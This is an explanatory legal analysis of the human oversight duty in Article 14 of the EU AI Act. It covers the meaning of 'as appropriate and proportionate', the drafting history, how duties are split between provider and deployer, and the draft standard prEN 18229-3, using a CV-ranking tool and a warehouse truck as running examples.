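# "As appropriate and proportionate": how far legal duties to enable human oversight of AI reach

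## Oversight duties and flexible legal wording

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person supervises an AI system while it is in use and can correct or stop it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes this a legal duty for some systems. Article 14 requires suppliers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system, question its output, and overrule or halt it. Overseers must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", a qualifier that adjusts how far the duty reaches (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Safety and data protection laws contain similar phrases, some of them decades old.

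Two products show why a legislator might want a phrase like "as appropriate and proportionate". The first is a program that ranks CVs. A company advertises a post, 400 people apply, the program ranks them and a recruiter reads the top twenty. An unfair ranking may go unnoticed for a long time, because the applicant in place 310 gets a refusal and never learns why. The recruiter needs time, information about what the program gives weight to and where it tends to go wrong, and a way to move a candidate back up the list. A stop button adds very little, since the recruiter can already close the window.

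A driverless truck that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also walk can harm someone in about a second. No supervisor can review each steering decision, and an explanation of why the truck chose the left aisle would not protect a person standing in it. A person needs to be able to halt the truck, and it needs to halt safely, without shedding its load.

A single oversight design would suit at least one of these products badly. So Article 14 describes five abilities but prescribes almost no devices for providing them. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves open how much of each ability a given system needs, and the Act divides that decision among several parties.

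### Who owes what under the AI Act

The oversight duty covers only *high-risk* AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, if Annex III to the Act lists that use (examples include hiring, education, credit and policing). It can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside safety assessment.

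The CV ranker falls under Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission's more detailed *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) count tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) adds that a tool that materially influences a hiring decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the final choice. An employer therefore cannot avoid the rules by pointing to the recruiter, since the oversight duty exists to equip that person.

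Two parties carry the main duties. The *provider* develops the system, or has somebody develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses it in a professional capacity. For the CV ranker, these would be a software house and an employer. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16*, the provider must make sure that the system meets all of the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and must demonstrate this to an authority that makes a reasoned request. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Within those limits, deployers may organise their staff as they like. Roughly, the provider makes oversight possible and the deployer supplies the overseer. The employer is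 therefore probably at fault if a recruiter has a good interface but only four seconds per candidate, while the software house probably is if she has plenty of time but sees only a column of scores.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the European Commission's *Article 43* has the provider do this itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks its design process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale. The company that sells a CV ranker is therefore the first to decide what "appropriate and proportionate" means for it. The Commission can move these uses to outside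 assessment if self-assessment works badly.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Providers may assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission can adopt common specifications in their place. Providers that have fully applied neither need a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. AI in regulated products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the product's own law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added.

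After sale, *market surveillance authorities* take over. These national bodies check products and can order companies to correct or withdraw them. Deployers must suspend a system and alert both the provider and the authority if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in the summer of 2026, gives part of the authorities' work to the AI Office, a department of the Commission. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model they run on. It would supervise a CV ranker that a large AI developer builds on its own model, while a national authority would ordinarily supervise one that a software house builds on somebody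 else's model. The AI Office can demand access to a system and explanations of it, inspect premises and order a provider to fix problems within a reasonable period.

It can also impose fines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99* covers Article 14 indirectly, by penalising breaches of Article 16, which obliges providers to comply with Article 14. It also penalises breaches of the deployer's duties in Article 26. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", the lower of the two applies. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million up to €150,000. In setting the amount, authorities must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what measures the company had taken.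 A company that misread the qualifier in good faith might therefore receive a smaller fine, but it would still be in breach.

Article 14 does not directly bind the warehouse truck's manufacturer, because the 2026 amendment removed machinery from the products to which the Act's design requirements apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, with a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act. These will cover AI that serves a safety function or whose failure would endanger people, provided the machine needs an outside assessment. Software that detects pedestrians would be the obvious example, while software that only finds efficient routes would not be covered unless its failure could hurt someone.

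Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes a practical benefit for manufacturers, who in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the change "so concerning" because a failure of AI that protects workers can injure or kill them. How much protection is lost depends on what the Commission writes. Its text must reflect the Act's requirements but need not copy their words, so the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" may or may not be kept. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26, so a warehouse's duty to put a competent person in charge of the truck will have to come mainly from workplace safety law.

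### The timetable

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in products. Technical standards and national authorities were running late, and the EU postponed the duties through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as the CV ranker, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that remain directly under the Act. The new machinery requirements must also apply by 2 August 2028.

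A high-risk system that a provider lawfully put on the market before the relevant date is also exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. Selling or supplying one unit before that date is enough, since the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union explain that later units of the same type and model share the exemption as long as the design stays the same. A CV ranker first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale without meeting Article 14, though most AI products change often and may not keep the exemption for long. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

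No court has yet applied Article 14, since it does not yet bind anyone. The Commission is to publish guidelines on the Act's design requirements, and authorities will probably follow them, but the guidelines will not be binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in discussing the draft guidelines on classification. A provider designing a product for 2027 therefore has to work out what "as appropriate and proportionate" means before any court has interpreted it.

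### Fixed rules and flexible norms

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a *fixed rule* because the legislator decides its content in advance. Anyone who drives at 55 breaks it, whether on an empty road or outside a busy school. "Drive with reasonable care" is a *flexible norm*, whose content depends on circumstances such as fog, ice, or children on the pavement. Someone driving at 45 in thick fog is within the speed limit but may still be breaching the duty of care.

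A flexible norm is still binding. A driver first judges how much care the road calls for, but a court can later disagree. Similarly, under Article 14, a provider may conclude during its self-assessment that a certain override function would not be "appropriate" for its product, but a market surveillance authority, and later a court, can disagree.

Legislators often combine fixed rules with flexible norms. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", but for at least six months. Article 14 also sets a fixed rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with an exception in areas such as policing and border control. Flexible norms also tend to become more specific over time, as courts decide cases and professional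 bodies set out what competent practice is. That process has barely begun for Article 14, so older laws with similar wording are worth studying.

### Three senses of "proportionate"

Lawyers use "proportionate" in at least three senses, and the sections that follow ask of each legal text which one it carries.

In constitutional law, proportionality is a test for laws and acts of the state. A court asks whether a measure can help to achieve a legitimate aim (suitability), whether a milder measure would work equally well (necessity), and whether the burden is excessive in relation to the aim. The test protects people and companies against public power. EU legislators relied on it in 2026 when they banned certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but the legislators called those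 restrictions proportionate because they were narrowly drawn. The test does not fit Article 14 directly, because a software company deciding what to show a recruiter is not exercising public power. It can still apply at the enforcement stage, when an authority uses public power to order a redesign.

"Proportionate" can also describe a duty that grows and shrinks with risk. Another paragraph of Article 14 takes this approach, requiring oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". That list includes neither cost nor the size of the company. Size does matter in Article 17, which lets providers run quality management that is "proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation". Applying that meaning to Article 14 would give job applicants less protection from a small firm's ranking tool than from a large firm's. Article 17 itself is evidence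 against this reading, since it requires every provider to keep the rigour and level of protection needed for compliance.

In the remaining sense of "proportionate", a company may leave out a safeguard if it costs too much for the good it does. The 2026 legislators came close to this sense when they made registration "more proportionate" for systems that appear in Annex III but pose no significant risk, cutting paperwork that they thought added little to public accountability. Laws of this type differ in how far the cost must exceed the benefit before a company is excused from the duty.

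The meaning of "proportionate" matters most when a safeguard is expensive. Suppose a software company sells its CV ranker to small employers for €3,000 a year, and a display explaining each candidate's position would cost €400,000 to build. If the duty scales with risk, the price is irrelevant, because the tool influences who gets work and recruiters need enough explanation to catch a bad ranking. If the duty depends on weighing cost against benefit, the company can compare the €400,000 with the number of applicants the display would help, and with few customers it may be able to justify not building it. The constitutional test would apply only if an authority ordered the company to build the display. The dispute would then depend largely on whether a cheaper measure would protect applicants just as well, perhaps a warning about known weaknesses and a random sample of low-ranked CVs for the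 recruiter to read.

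## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: the text and its drafting history

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" occurs once in Article 14, in the fourth of its five paragraphs. A company that hopes to leave out a €400,000 display also has to consider the other four paragraphs, and the phrase is not attached to most of their requirements.

### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 sets the basic requirement that providers design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them for as long as the systems are in use. In the text that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the word "appropriate" in this paragraph describes the interface tools (screens, alerts, controls), not the oversight. A provider can therefore argue about which tools suit its product, but it has hardly any room to argue that ineffective oversight is good enough.

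"Effectively" rules out a person who is there only for show. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper that classifies the ways people take part in running AI systems, describes somebody who is part of the decision chain but only rubber-stamps automated output, which provides no meaningful oversight. The paper also argues that an overseer need not take part in every decision, as long as she can step in. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) likewise reads Article 14 as requiring the ability to override rather than a person's presence. So a recruiter who approves every shortlist within seconds probably does not oversee the CV ranker effectively, while one who checks thirty low-ranked CVs a week and can reopen any ranking might, even though she never sees most of the applicants.

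The legal scholar Melanie Fink wrote a chapter on Article 14 for a book published in May 2026. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), the chapter groups the requirements of effective oversight under three markers: the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment. Fink also warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. The working environment matters for the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" because a provider can design a system to be understandable but has little influence over a recruiter's workload or a manager who disapproves of overrides.

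Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a provider could foresee that an employer might use the CV ranker as an automatic filter by never looking below place twenty. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot use a human check as a substitute for testing the ranker for bias.

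Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with risk, autonomy and context. A ranker that sends out rejections by itself needs stronger measures than one that only sorts a list. The provider can build measures into the system "when technically feasible", identify measures appropriate for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The feasibility condition concerns technology, not price, so an expensive display is still technically feasible.

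Paragraph 4 then lists the five abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate":

- to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations properly and monitor its operation, partly so that they can detect and deal with anomalies;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends;
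- to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
- to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Some of the items are more flexible than others. The ability to understand is qualified by "properly", "relevant" and "duly", so a provider could scale it even without the opening qualifier. The ability to override, by contrast, applies "in any particular situation", which leaves no obvious class of cases in which the recruiter may be prevented from overriding the ranking.

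Paragraph 5 adds the two-person check for remote biometric identification because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The recital eases the check by allowing the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It may also be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications automatically. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

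The exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only where "Union or national law" considers the two-person check disproportionate. A legislature must make that judgment, so a police force cannot exempt itself on the grounds that it is short of staff.

### Qualifiers in neighbouring provisions

Recitals explain an EU law but create no duties of their own. Under recital 73, oversight measures should, "where appropriate", guarantee that the system has built-in constraints that it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. The recital also calls it "essential, as appropriate," that systems include mechanisms to guide the overseer on whether, when and how to intervene. That awkward phrase makes most sense if every system needs some such mechanism and the circumstances determine which.

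Under Article 8(1), providers must meet all the design requirements taking into account the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The standard for adequate oversight can therefore rise as better tools become normal in the field. Article 9(5), on risk management, requires the residual risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Providers must first reduce risk through design, as far as technically feasible, and then mitigate further "where appropriate". This limits what the qualifier in Article 14 can excuse, because a provider that cuts back one of the five abilities as disproportionate must still be able to defend the remaining risk as acceptable.

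Article 13(3)(d) requires, without qualification, that the instructions for use describe the oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret the output. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes other items in the same list conditional. Providers must describe how the system performs for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", and must supply certain explanatory information only "where applicable". The drafters evidently had wording available for information that a provider may sometimes omit.

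Article 26(2), which requires deployers to appoint the overseers, has no phrase like "as appropriate and proportionate" either. It requires that overseers have the "necessary" training and authority. A recruiter needs less training than a radiologist, but an employer cannot argue that giving recruiters authority to overrule the ranking would be disproportionate.

### Where the provider's duty ends

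*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also describes the division of work between provider and deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the Act more prescriptive for providers, who have the five abilities to address. For deployers, the paper identifies only one explicit oversight obligation, which is to put competent people in charge.

The deployer also depends on the provider's decisions. Article 26(3), in the final text of 2024 from the Council of the European Union, ties the deployer's freedom to organise its staff to the oversight measures "indicated by the provider". If a provider of recruitment software considers regular checks of rejected CVs disproportionate and leaves them out of the instructions, the employer has no such measure to implement. The employer must still monitor the system and suspend it if a risk of the relevant kind appears, but the provider makes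 the first judgement about proportionality, and that judgement shapes every customer's oversight.

A provider cannot satisfy Article 14 by leaving all oversight measures to the deployer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for companies that use language models in hiring, including whether the measures left to the deployer are appropriate and feasible, and whether the provider has explained how to carry them out. Suppose the instructions tell recruiters to read a sample of low-ranked CVs, but the software displays only the top fifty. Recruiters cannot follow that instruction, so the provider has not supplied the system in a way that enables oversight. The paper also proposes a feedback mechanism through which provider and deployer refine the measures as new risks emerge. The Act partly provides for this by requiring deployers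 to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider.

### The negotiations of 2021 to 2024

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021. Some legal analysis still addresses the proposal, including *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025), although the enacted text differs from it on several points that matter here. Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, each drew up a position and then negotiated. A table the Council circulated in November 2023 shows the three institutions' versions beside the draft agreement, line by line.

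The Commission's version of paragraph 4 required oversight measures to enable people to do the listed things "as appropriate to the circumstances". Parliament and the Council both wrote "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances". The table credits the agreed wording to the Council but does not record why "proportionate" was added.

The same rewrite changed the sentence's grammar. In 2021 the qualifier came after "to do the following", so one could read it as describing the overseer, who would monitor or override the system as the situation required. In the later versions it comes after "are enabled", so it clearly adjusts what the provider has to make possible. The subject also changed from the oversight measures to the system itself, which the provider must supply in a form that enables oversight.

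The Commission had also wanted overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Hardly anyone fully understands a large neural network, including the people who train it, so the duty would have been close to impossible to meet for many products. Parliament preferred "sufficiently understand" and the Council "understand", and the negotiators settled on "properly understand". They also cut the words "as soon as possible" from the clause on detecting and addressing anomalies.

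Parliament tried to qualify paragraph 1 as well, by requiring effective oversight "as proportionate to the risks associated with those systems". The negotiators dropped this and kept the Commission's unqualified sentence. Parliament also wanted oversight under paragraph 3 to take account of the specific risks, the level of automation and the context. Neither the Commission's nor the Council's version of that paragraph had contained a similar requirement. The negotiators kept Parliament's idea but reworded it to require that measures be "commensurate". The final text therefore scales oversight by risk in paragraph 3 but not in paragraph 1, whether or not the negotiators intended this.

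Parliament also amended the stop-button provision to say that the system should come to a halt "in a safe state", which became law, and to add an exception for cases in which human interference would increase the risks or harm performance, which did not. The exception was probably meant for systems such as a program that controls a ventilator, where cutting the machine off could kill the patient. But "a safe state" already covers much of that problem, because a ventilator can fall back to a fixed breathing rate and count as safely halted. A softer version of the exception appears in quotation marks in the table's column for the Council presidency's position. Nothing like it appears in Article 14 or recital 73, although EU machinery law has an exception to its emergency-stop requirement.

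The original proposal included the two-person check. Parliament added the requirement of competence, training and authority. The Council added the word "separately" and the exemption for police, migration, border and asylum uses. In November 2023 the exemption was still in square brackets in the draft agreement, which usually mark unsettled text. The brackets are gone in *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a copy of the 21 January 2024 draft that the Austrian law firm Schönherr circulated.

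### How "to the circumstances" disappeared

That January draft still has "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances". The version Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, has "as appropriate and proportionate to the following circumstances", then a colon and the five abilities. The sentence does not make sense, because understanding a system and being able to stop it are not circumstances. According to a note on the adopted text, it had not yet undergone "legal-linguistic finalisation".

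The EU's lawyer-linguists, who check that legislation is consistent and that its language versions match, then reviewed the text. Parliament published the result as a corrigendum, a formal correction, on 16 April, the legal information service DataGuidance reported in *EU* (2024). The responsible committees approved it two days later. On 24 April members of Parliament raised no objections, Agence Europe reported in *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024). In the Act as published on 12 July, the colon comes directly after "as appropriate and proportionate".

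| Date | Text | Words that qualify the five abilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | "as appropriate to the circumstances" |
| November 2023 | Parliament's position, Council's position and draft agreement | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" |
| 21 January 2024 | Final draft | "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" |
| 13 March 2024 | Text adopted by Parliament | "as appropriate and proportionate to the following circumstances" |
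| 12 July 2024 | Act as published | "as appropriate and proportionate" |

The words therefore disappeared after the March vote, almost certainly in the April corrigendum. Nobody seems to have given a public reason. CECE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a note from the European association of construction equipment makers, says the corrigendum was meant to ensure legal consistency and linguistic precision. DataGuidance mentions errors in language and numbering. Neither discusses paragraph 4.

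The deletion was most likely an editorial correction. The stray word "following" made the sentence nonsensical, and somebody probably fixed it by deleting the whole phrase instead of just that word. Other changes to Article 14 also look editorial. In the same sentence, "the user", a term left over from the proposal, became "the deployer" in the published Act, and in paragraph 3 "commensurate to" became "commensurate with".

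The deletion is therefore weak evidence of what the legislators intended. Paragraph 3 still refers to context of use, so a regulator cannot plausibly claim that they meant to make circumstances irrelevant. But a court has to interpret the published text, and "proportionate" is no longer followed by "to the circumstances". That phrase was broad enough that a small software company might have argued that it covered a limited budget. The word now has no object in its own sentence, and the nearest candidates are the three factors in paragraph 3, which all describe the system and its use.

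The 2026 amendment did not change Article 14. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks new and amended passages, and it marks none in Article 14.

EU legislation is equally authentic in all the official languages, and the Court of Justice compares the versions when the meaning is doubtful. A version whose qualifier meant "in those cases where it is appropriate" would favour providers who want to leave an ability out, while one that meant "to an appropriate extent" would count against them. Neither could settle the question alone, since the Court also considers the law's purpose and structure. The corrections that the Council circulated in September 2025, in *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), contain nothing on Article 14 for the German, French or Spanish versions. Such corrections can change the meaning of a provision,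 as when one of the German ones restores a missing "not" in the definition of biometric categorisation.

### Three readings of the qualifier

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) has at least three possible readings. On the *optional* reading, it determines whether a system needs a given ability at all. On the *scaling* reading, every high-risk system needs all five abilities, and the phrase determines how far each must go. On the *repetition* reading, it restates paragraph 3 and changes nothing.

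The three readings treat the CV ranker's stop function differently. Under the optional reading, the provider can record in its technical documentation that a program which sorts documents needs no stop function. Under the scaling reading, the ranker needs one, but it may be enough that the recruiter can close the window and no candidate receives a rejection in the meantime. Under the repetition reading, only the oversight measures as a whole have to match the ranker's risks, autonomy and context.

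The wording gives the optional reading some support. Article 20 obliges the provider of a non-compliant system to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate", which plainly means that the provider picks whichever response fits. But "or" joins the items in that list, while Article 14(4) has neither "or" nor "and" between its abilities. Article 16 also lists the provider's main duties without a conjunction, and nobody supposes that a provider may choose among those.

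A better argument for the optional reading is that some abilities do not seem to come in degrees. A recruiter can either override the ranking or she cannot, so the qualifier would have no effect on that ability unless it could remove the requirement to provide it. This is less persuasive for real products, where overrides differ in degree and the provider has to decide how they work. An override can take one click, or a support ticket and a three-day wait. It can apply to one candidate or a whole batch, and it can come before or after a rejection goes out.

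The structure of the article is also evidence against the optional reading. The legislators wrote that the two-person check "shall not apply" where it is disproportionate, and they named who decides. When they wanted to let a provider omit something from the instructions, they used "where applicable" or "when appropriate". Paragraph 4 has neither kind of wording. It would be odd if each provider could remove a whole ability based on its own assessment, while police forces need legislation to be exempt from the two-person check.

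The drafting history supports the same reading, though more weakly. Parliament put the general qualifier into paragraph 4 and also wrote a special exception for the stop button. It would hardly have needed the exception if the qualifier already allowed a provider to omit the button. But the negotiators may have dropped the exception because they thought the qualifier covered it. The November 2023 table records the deletion without a reason, so the argument from drafting history should not carry much weight.

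The repetition reading has support, though lawyers may not like it. The Commission's non-binding summary of Article 14 describes oversight measures as "proportional" to risks, autonomy and context, as if "proportionate" in paragraph 4 and "commensurate" in paragraph 3 were interchangeable. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* does much the same, adding intended purpose as a factor. Such a duplication could have arisen during drafting. In the Council's version, only paragraph 4 contained general scaling language. The negotiators took that paragraph from the Council and the idea behind paragraph 3 from Parliament, so the final text may contain both institutions' ways of saying the same thing.

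Courts are nevertheless reluctant to treat words in a statute as surplus. When a provision has several possible readings, the Court of Justice also prefers one that preserves its practical effect. Paragraph 3 concerns measures, while paragraph 4 concerns what people can do. A CV ranker might have an excellent stop function, detailed logs and a strict approval procedure, but be used by recruiters who have no idea what the scores mean. Together, the measures might look commensurate with the risk. But paragraph 4 focuses on each ability separately, and this ranker would fail on interpretation.

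The principle of practical effect counts against the optional reading too. If providers could drop abilities one by one, each for a plausible reason, the duty of effective oversight in paragraph 1 could shrink to very little. The principle also rules out the opposite reading, that every system needs all five abilities at full strength, because the qualifier would then mean nothing.

The scaling reading fits the text best, and paragraph 3 supplies most of the factors. In an easy case, such as the ranker's stop function, it gives almost the same result as the optional reading. But the provider must still identify something that supplies the ability, even if it is only a window that closes, and a market surveillance authority can check whether it works.

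### Agents, aggregates and cost

Most commentary concentrates on effectiveness, so it does little to help choose among the readings. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* lists the five abilities as things overseers must be able to do and omits the qualifier. The Commission's summary omits it too. These omissions are weak evidence for the scaling reading, because any summary leaves a lot out, and the Commission's also doesn't mention stopping the system.

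The disagreement is clearer over AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that paragraph 4 presupposes a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents in practice. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* insists that oversight must be effective even for agents, and proposes a framework of "anticipatory" oversight, mapped onto the five abilities. The choice of reading would change what a provider must do for an agent that screens applicants, arranges interviews and sends rejections overnight. If the abilities are optional, the provider could call the power to reverse a rejection inappropriate for so fast a system, and the people most exposed to automation would get the least protection from it. On the scaling reading, the provider would have to change the design, perhaps by holding rejections until a recruiter has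 had a working day to look at them. If no design allows effective oversight, paragraph 1 on its face keeps the agent off the market.

A related difficulty arises when overseers look at patterns instead of individual cases. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, describes a system that decides on employees' pay rises, where the overseer does not analyse individual decisions and only makes sure that the results stay within a defined level of parity. This may be enough for the ability to monitor, and better than reading decisions one at a time, because unequal treatment often shows up only in the totals. But the ability to override "in any particular situation" is still needed. If one employee's rise is plainly a mistake, somebody has to be able to change it, even if nobody routinely reviews individual decisions.

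The remaining measure is the €400,000 display. Article 14 does not mention cost, and its one reference to feasibility is technical. The recital's remark about avoiding "unnecessary burden or delays" concerns only the two-person check. None of this amounts to a British-style test of cost against risk. But "proportionate" is open to interpretation, and the Council must have wanted it to add something to "appropriate". A modest role for cost would fit the text, allowing the company to choose the cheaper of two measures that enable recruiters to interpret the ranking equally well. It could then replace the display with a short written explanation for each candidate, if recruiters who read the explanations catch bad rankings. Whether they do needs to be tested, and the draft technical standard and experiments with overseers are more directly relevant to that question than the wording of paragraph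 4.

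## Technical standards, official guidance and tests of oversight

A software company that would rather write short explanations than build a €400,000 display has to judge what is proportionate before a court rules on it. Until then, it will mostly rely on a draft technical standard and non-binding official guidance. Neither can establish whether recruiters who read the explanations catch bad rankings, so someone has to test this with recruiters.

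### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Providers don't have to follow a technical standard to comply with the Act, but most probably will because of the *presumption of conformity*. If a product complies with a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which then have to disprove conformity. Without the presumption, the provider of a CV ranker has to prove compliance itself.

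The process starts with a request from the Commission. It sent the first request for AI standards to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final, and issued an updated one in 2025. Human oversight is one of the ten areas in which it asked for standards. JTC 21, a joint committee that the two bodies set up in June 2021, drafts them. Its experts join through national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings to advise and to spot problems early, but they do not draft.

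Outside consultants normally have five weeks to check whether a draft fits the law, according to CEN-CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*. National bodies then collect comments and vote on the draft in a *public enquiry*. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported that the draft on quality management failed its vote in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments. By October, however, it was the only finished standard.

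Once the standards bodies publish a standard, the Commission reviews its substance and decides whether to cite it. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements, and the presumption covers only those matches. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), points out that a document containing only recommendations cannot give rise to the presumption. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a document on human oversight, numbered 42105. A Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, gives its scope as guidance on human control and monitoring. Providers may find it useful, but following it would not shift the burden of proof.

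The JRC wanted the European standard to set clear requirements for how a provider selects oversight measures, puts them in place and tests whether they reduce risk, with people taking part in the tests "as required". It did not expect the standard to prescribe measures for every kind of system. Under such a standard, an authority would check whether the provider used a sound method to decide how much explanation is proportionate, rather than decide the right amount itself. This is easier to check, though a company can follow a sound method and still choose a poor interface.

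The draft standard on risk management leaves a similar gap. It requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels, according to iTeh's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, about eight months before Article 14 starts to apply to CV rankers. One reason AI is hard to standardise, according to Bisconti and Galisai's *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), is that its behaviour is partly random and depends on data. With human oversight, the overseer's behaviour is another source of variation.

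### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a proposed European standard). It has existed as a separate document only since 2026. In February, human oversight still shared a draft with logging and transparency. In March, the Serbian project page, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), listed a Part 3 on both transparency and human oversight. By the summer, Part 3 covered only human oversight.

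The British standards body, BSI, published its copy for comment on 30 July (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Its German counterpart, DIN, published its own on 7 August and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Providers cannot claim a presumption of conformity from the standard until the committee has dealt with the comments and the Commission has cited the finished version.

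The draft is meant mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it is not specific to any sector. It contains both requirements and guidance. Standards conventionally use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, so how much the draft requires will depend largely on which verb each provision uses.

The draft costs at least €105.20, but DIN publishes its table of contents for free. The table lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The headings under risk management cover risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", selecting and documenting measures, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft therefore appears to connect the choice of measures with a system's risks and the time people have to react, but the headings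 do not show how.

It is sensible to scale oversight measures by reaction time. A recruiter who reviews the same CVs with the same care protects applicants much better if the software holds rejections until the next working day than if it sends them at once, and adding the delay costs the software company almost nothing.

The draft has a separate part on measures that the deployer carries out. One of its headings, "limitations on residual risk", suggests a limit on how much risk a provider can leave for deployers to manage, which is consistent with the Act's rule that design comes first. Another heading concerns "overload and conflict". Overload can occur, for example, when a person has too many alerts to deal with.

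There are separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for bringing the system to a safe state. No heading contains the words "appropriate" or "proportionate", so the public material does not settle whether a provider can omit one of the five abilities or only scale it, which is where readings of Article 14(4) differ. "Testing for automation bias" also has its own heading. Many providers will have to study how people use their products if the clause under that heading is a requirement, but they can probably claim the presumption without doing so if it is a recommendation.

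Outsiders have had little chance to influence such choices because the standards bodies keep their working drafts confidential. In July 2025, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, received a complaint about this. The Ombudsman's opening questions included what the Commission would do about a deficient standard and whether it would replace one with its own common specifications. In April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies during drafting (Anjinho, 2026).

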